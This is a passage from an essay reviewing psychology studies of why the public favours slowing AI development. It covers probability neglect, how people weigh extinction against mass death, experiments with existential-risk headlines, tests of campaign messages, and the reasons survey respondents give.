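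For example, a student might say that avoiding fever is worth 20 francs and avoiding insomnia is worth 25. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, and the other has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.5 francs, so the second drug is the better choice. A student who ignores the probabilities will choose the first, because fever is the milder outcome.

The students chose the option with the better expected value in 61% of the problems about money but only 49% of those about side effects. On average, they reversed their choice in 46% of the problems. Unrelated sets of choices with those success rates would disagree about 50% of the time, so a student's choice between two bets barely predicted the same student's choice between the matching drugs.

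Some of those reversals were probably inconsistency that might also have appeared if the students had faced the same bets twice. But in a later study, Pachur and colleagues recorded which information people looked at, and found that participants paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects. This is better evidence for probability neglect than the kiss experiment, though applying it to human extinction is a large extrapolation from side effects such as insomnia.

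Complete neglect of probability doesn't fit the Australian survey very well. Anyone who reacted the same way to a 5% risk and a 0.5% risk would have seen nothing to gain from the ten-year delay, yet 80% supported it. Some may have liked the idea of a lower risk without caring how much lower it was. But they saw both figures, and people judge numbers better when they can compare them.

People seem to react most strongly to the difference between no risk and some risk. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Viscusi and Magat on insect spray poisoning. People would pay considerably more to cut the risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second cut prevents twice as many poisonings. This may partly explain the appeal of requiring that superhuman AI be "proven safe". It may also have made the 1% risk look worse to Australians who thought of the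 current risk as zero.

Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman in which anxious people chose more cautiously than calm people for themselves, but not for others. If dread makes people refuse the 1% risk, they should therefore refuse it more often for themselves than when choosing for strangers. An objection to imposing risks on others should instead make them refuse more often for strangers.

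### Extinction and near-extinction

Concern for future generations justifies refusing the 1% risk only if extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Most people don't seem to think it is unless someone prompts them.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Most chose the first, as the philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the thought experiment, had expected. Parfit himself chose the second, because survivors could rebuild civilisation but extinction would end humanity's future.

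Other participants saw different versions of the question. The table shows how many thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one.

| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
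| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the human victims. Zebras arouse less sympathy, so participants found it easier to think about the loss of the species. In this case, feeling may lead people to give extinction too little weight.

The unprompted answers imply a limit on how bad people think extinction is. Suppose losing the remaining years of everyone now alive counts as 1, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people counts as 0.8. Anyone who sees a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying than between 80% dying and extinction must then rate extinction as less than twice as bad as the 80% catastrophe, or below 1.6.

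That is far below the value of about 50 that would justify refusing the Australian offer. With 1.6, the break-even risk for a person with 40 years left is about 24%. The 0.8 is probably too low because it leaves out the survivors' grief and hardship, but doubling it would only raise the limit on extinction to 3.2.

If Australians resemble the British, about a quarter would think extinction uniquely bad without being prompted. Half refused the 1% risk, so even if that whole quarter refused it, their view of extinction could explain only about half of the refusals.

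The reminder of the long-term future was a few sentences explaining that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that left survivors and go on to a long future, but that extinction would rule this out. Participants could have worked that out without help, yet reading it changed the answers of roughly a quarter of the British sample. Many people's views on extinction are evidently unsettled, and thinking about what extinction means can give them more reason for caution. The reminder was one-sided, though, and a text about the cures that future people might miss could have pushed opinion about AI the other way.

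Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans how likely human extinction is within a century, from any cause, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%. In a Chinese sample, they were 15% and 40%.

Many of the Americans seem to have contradicted themselves. In the same survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, but 71% set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that it shouldn't be the highest priority, so at least 34% did both. Some of them may have taken "very highest priority" to mean "very important". When a different sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind improving law and order but ahead of improving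 transport.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower these thresholds by asking one group of Americans to consider a risk to a city of a million people before the same kind of risk to all of humanity. This group's median threshold for humanity was 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who hadn't considered the city. Even 9.5% seems high for anyone who judges risks by expected deaths. Humanity is about 8,000 times as large as the city, so a person who would make an 8% risk to the city the top priority should do the same for a 0.001% risk to humanity.

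The exercise lowered people's thresholds but had no detectable effect on how they would divide resources between extinction risks and problems such as health care. A person who refuses a 1% risk in one question may not apply any such limit to other decisions, which is a reason to be cautious about the break-even risks that economists can infer from a survey answer.

### Headlines about catastrophe

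The experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives showed that bad news about risk can lower people's estimates of benefit. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, collected the data for a similar test with AI. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic.

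Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The table gives the average effect of reading headlines about existential risk, compared with seeing no headlines.

| Judgment | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
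| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the effect in the first row was clear both times. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, none of the effects on immediate harms in the third experiment was significant.

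The existential headlines about AI seem to have changed what people believed about one danger more than how they felt about the technology. If the headlines had worked by making people feel worse about AI in general, they should have raised ratings of every kind of risk, but their effect was narrower. By contrast, Loewenstein and colleagues describe an older experiment by Johnson and Tversky in which sad newspaper articles raised people's estimates of the risk from a variety of causes of death.

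The more direct test of affective spillover is whether the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi plot these ratings for each group in the third experiment, but they don't report the headlines' effect on them. They have published the data, so another researcher could calculate that effect.

Even so, the experiment was probably too small to settle the matter. In the replication of Finucane's study, the spillover was a little under half the size of the direct effect. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, so a similar spillover would lower benefit ratings by about 0.14 points. The published p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so an effect of that size could easily go undetected or appear twice as large by chance.

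An effect of 0.14 points would also be far too small to explain Daniel's caution, because at his weights, his benefit rating would have to fall by more than 2 points before he favoured delay. However, people who had already absorbed years of such news had less room to change their ratings.

A control group that reads nothing also makes it hard to tell the effect of reading about existential risk from the effect of reading about AI at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) deals with this problem in an experiment on AI experts, who each received one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth, the baseline, was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. An experiment on the public could use the same design and ask afterwards about cures as well as dangers.

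### Which warnings people find compelling

In all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people were more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested 18 campaign messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

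Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public for AI regulation, so they had a practical interest in finding out what works and no obvious reason to play down extinction. But they slightly overstate the result when their summary calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth out of six.

The method only ranks messages against one another and doesn't measure how many people each one persuades, so a message about extinction could come last and still persuade many. But if dread of extinction were the main source of public caution about AI, messages about it would probably have ranked higher. Worries about work and family probably explain more of the majority support for slower development.

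Those worries can be just as emotional. In the researchers' focus groups, people kept returning to the cases of teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Someone with these stories in mind might well feel negatively about AI, and this might lower their estimate of its medical benefits even if they never think about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid messages about extinction partly because they don't like to think about death. If so, strong fear may make some people dismiss a danger instead of exaggerating it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment at a state fair in which visitors watched films about smoking and lung cancer. The most frightening film made them less willing to have an X-ray, though they also smoked less because of it. Feeling may therefore influence people's ratings of catastrophic risk even when those ratings are low.

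### The reasons people give

If the public's caution comes from a quick feeling, people who have to explain their answers might struggle to give reasons or might change their minds. Several researchers have asked people for such explanations.

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether developers should build AI for particular uses. About half judged five professional roles, including lawyer and primary school teacher, and the rest judged five personal uses, such as medical advice and meal planning. Participants explained each answer and said what would change their minds.

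The researchers used an AI model to sort the explanations, after checking its work against human judgments on 100 examples. Some people gave cost-benefit reasons, such as the time the system would save, while others gave rule-based reasons, such as the need for human empathy in certain work. People used rule-based reasons more when they rejected a use of AI than when they accepted it.

A rule-based objection doesn't depend on a low estimate of the benefits. Someone who thinks young children should have human teachers can accept that they would learn to read sooner with an AI. If much of the opposition to AI is rule-based, the way feelings distort estimates of its benefits matters less than the psychology experiments suggest, and the simple rule for Ruth and Daniel leaves out something important.

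But a rule is also convenient for someone who feels uneasy and can't say why, because it needs no evidence. The question about what would change people's minds helps show whether someone holds the rule they state. A participant who says that AI should never teach children, and then says it would be fine if AI made fewer mistakes, was apparently worried about mistakes.

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked a representative sample of 488 Germans to weigh risks against benefits explicitly. The survey covered two uses of generative AI, giving legal advice and helping to settle disputes. Participants described the risks and benefits they expected and explained how they weighed them when deciding whether the risks were acceptable. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that the public can identify a wide range of risks and benefits and reason about difficult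 trade-offs between them.

These people could evidently keep risk and benefit separate, at least when a researcher asked about each in turn. They may not do so when a pollster asks whether AI is moving too fast and they answer in a few seconds, so someone who can reason like Ruth may still usually answer like Daniel.

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers people who are less worried about catastrophe. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new online sample for their reasons and analysed the answers of 342 people who disagreed.

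People could give more than one reason. The most common, which 36% gave, was that other problems such as climate change were more important, while 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction and 22% said that it wasn't a threat yet. Only 9%, or about 30 people, mentioned AI's benefits.

A few answers fit the affect heuristic closely. One person, for example, disagreed because AI currently seems "much more beneficial than it is harmful". But if enthusiasm were the main reason people dismissed the risk of extinction, one might expect more than 9% to have mentioned the benefits.

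Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the true causes of their opinions and may invent reasons afterwards. For example, a person could say that climate change matters more than AI without realizing that they say so because they dislike alarming talk about AI. A researcher could test for this by re-interviewing the people who said "not yet". Several of them said that the AI of the time was too limited to be dangerous, and one complained that Siri couldn't even take down a text message. AI has become much more capable since then, so if that was their real reason, they should be more worried now.

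### Thinking for longer

The reasons people give for an opinion don't show whether they would still hold it after more thought. In the experiments by Schubert and colleagues, people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad. One would expect the opposite if concern about extinction were only a hasty reaction, though reflective people may also differ from others in their education or interests.

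Coleman and colleagues tried to change how people think by giving some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. These participants practised on examples such as a volcano that probably wouldn't erupt but could kill thousands of people. The researchers then told them to apply the method to human extinction.

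| Median answer | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction this century | 12% | 5% |
| Chance needed to make it the highest priority | 22% | 20% |

The training more than halved the typical estimate of the risk, perhaps because the examples made participants think about unlikely events. But it had no effect on the priority they gave to preventing extinction over problems such as education and homelessness. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average priority was −0.68 without training and −0.69 with it.

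Under the simple rule, a lower estimate of the risk should make caution less important. These participants seem to have held their priorities more firmly than the estimates meant to support them. If opinions about AI work the same way, correcting Daniel's estimate of the medical benefits might not change his answer to a poll. His dread would still have distorted the estimate, but the distortion would not be the reason for his caution.

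Fifteen minutes alone with a computer is only a modest test of whether reflection changes people's answers. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a forum of this kind in 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave. People's considered views on that subject are a poor guide to whether they would accept a ten-year delay to reduce the risk of extinction.

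A forum on the pace of AI development could ask participants, before and after, how many diseases they expect AI to help cure, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they favour delay. If discussion raised people's estimates of the benefits and many of them then switched to favouring speed, low estimates had probably caused their caution. If the estimates rose but support for delay stayed the same, most participants would look more like Ruth. The organisers would also need to survey a similar group who didn't attend, because a frightening news story in the same week could change everyone's answers.
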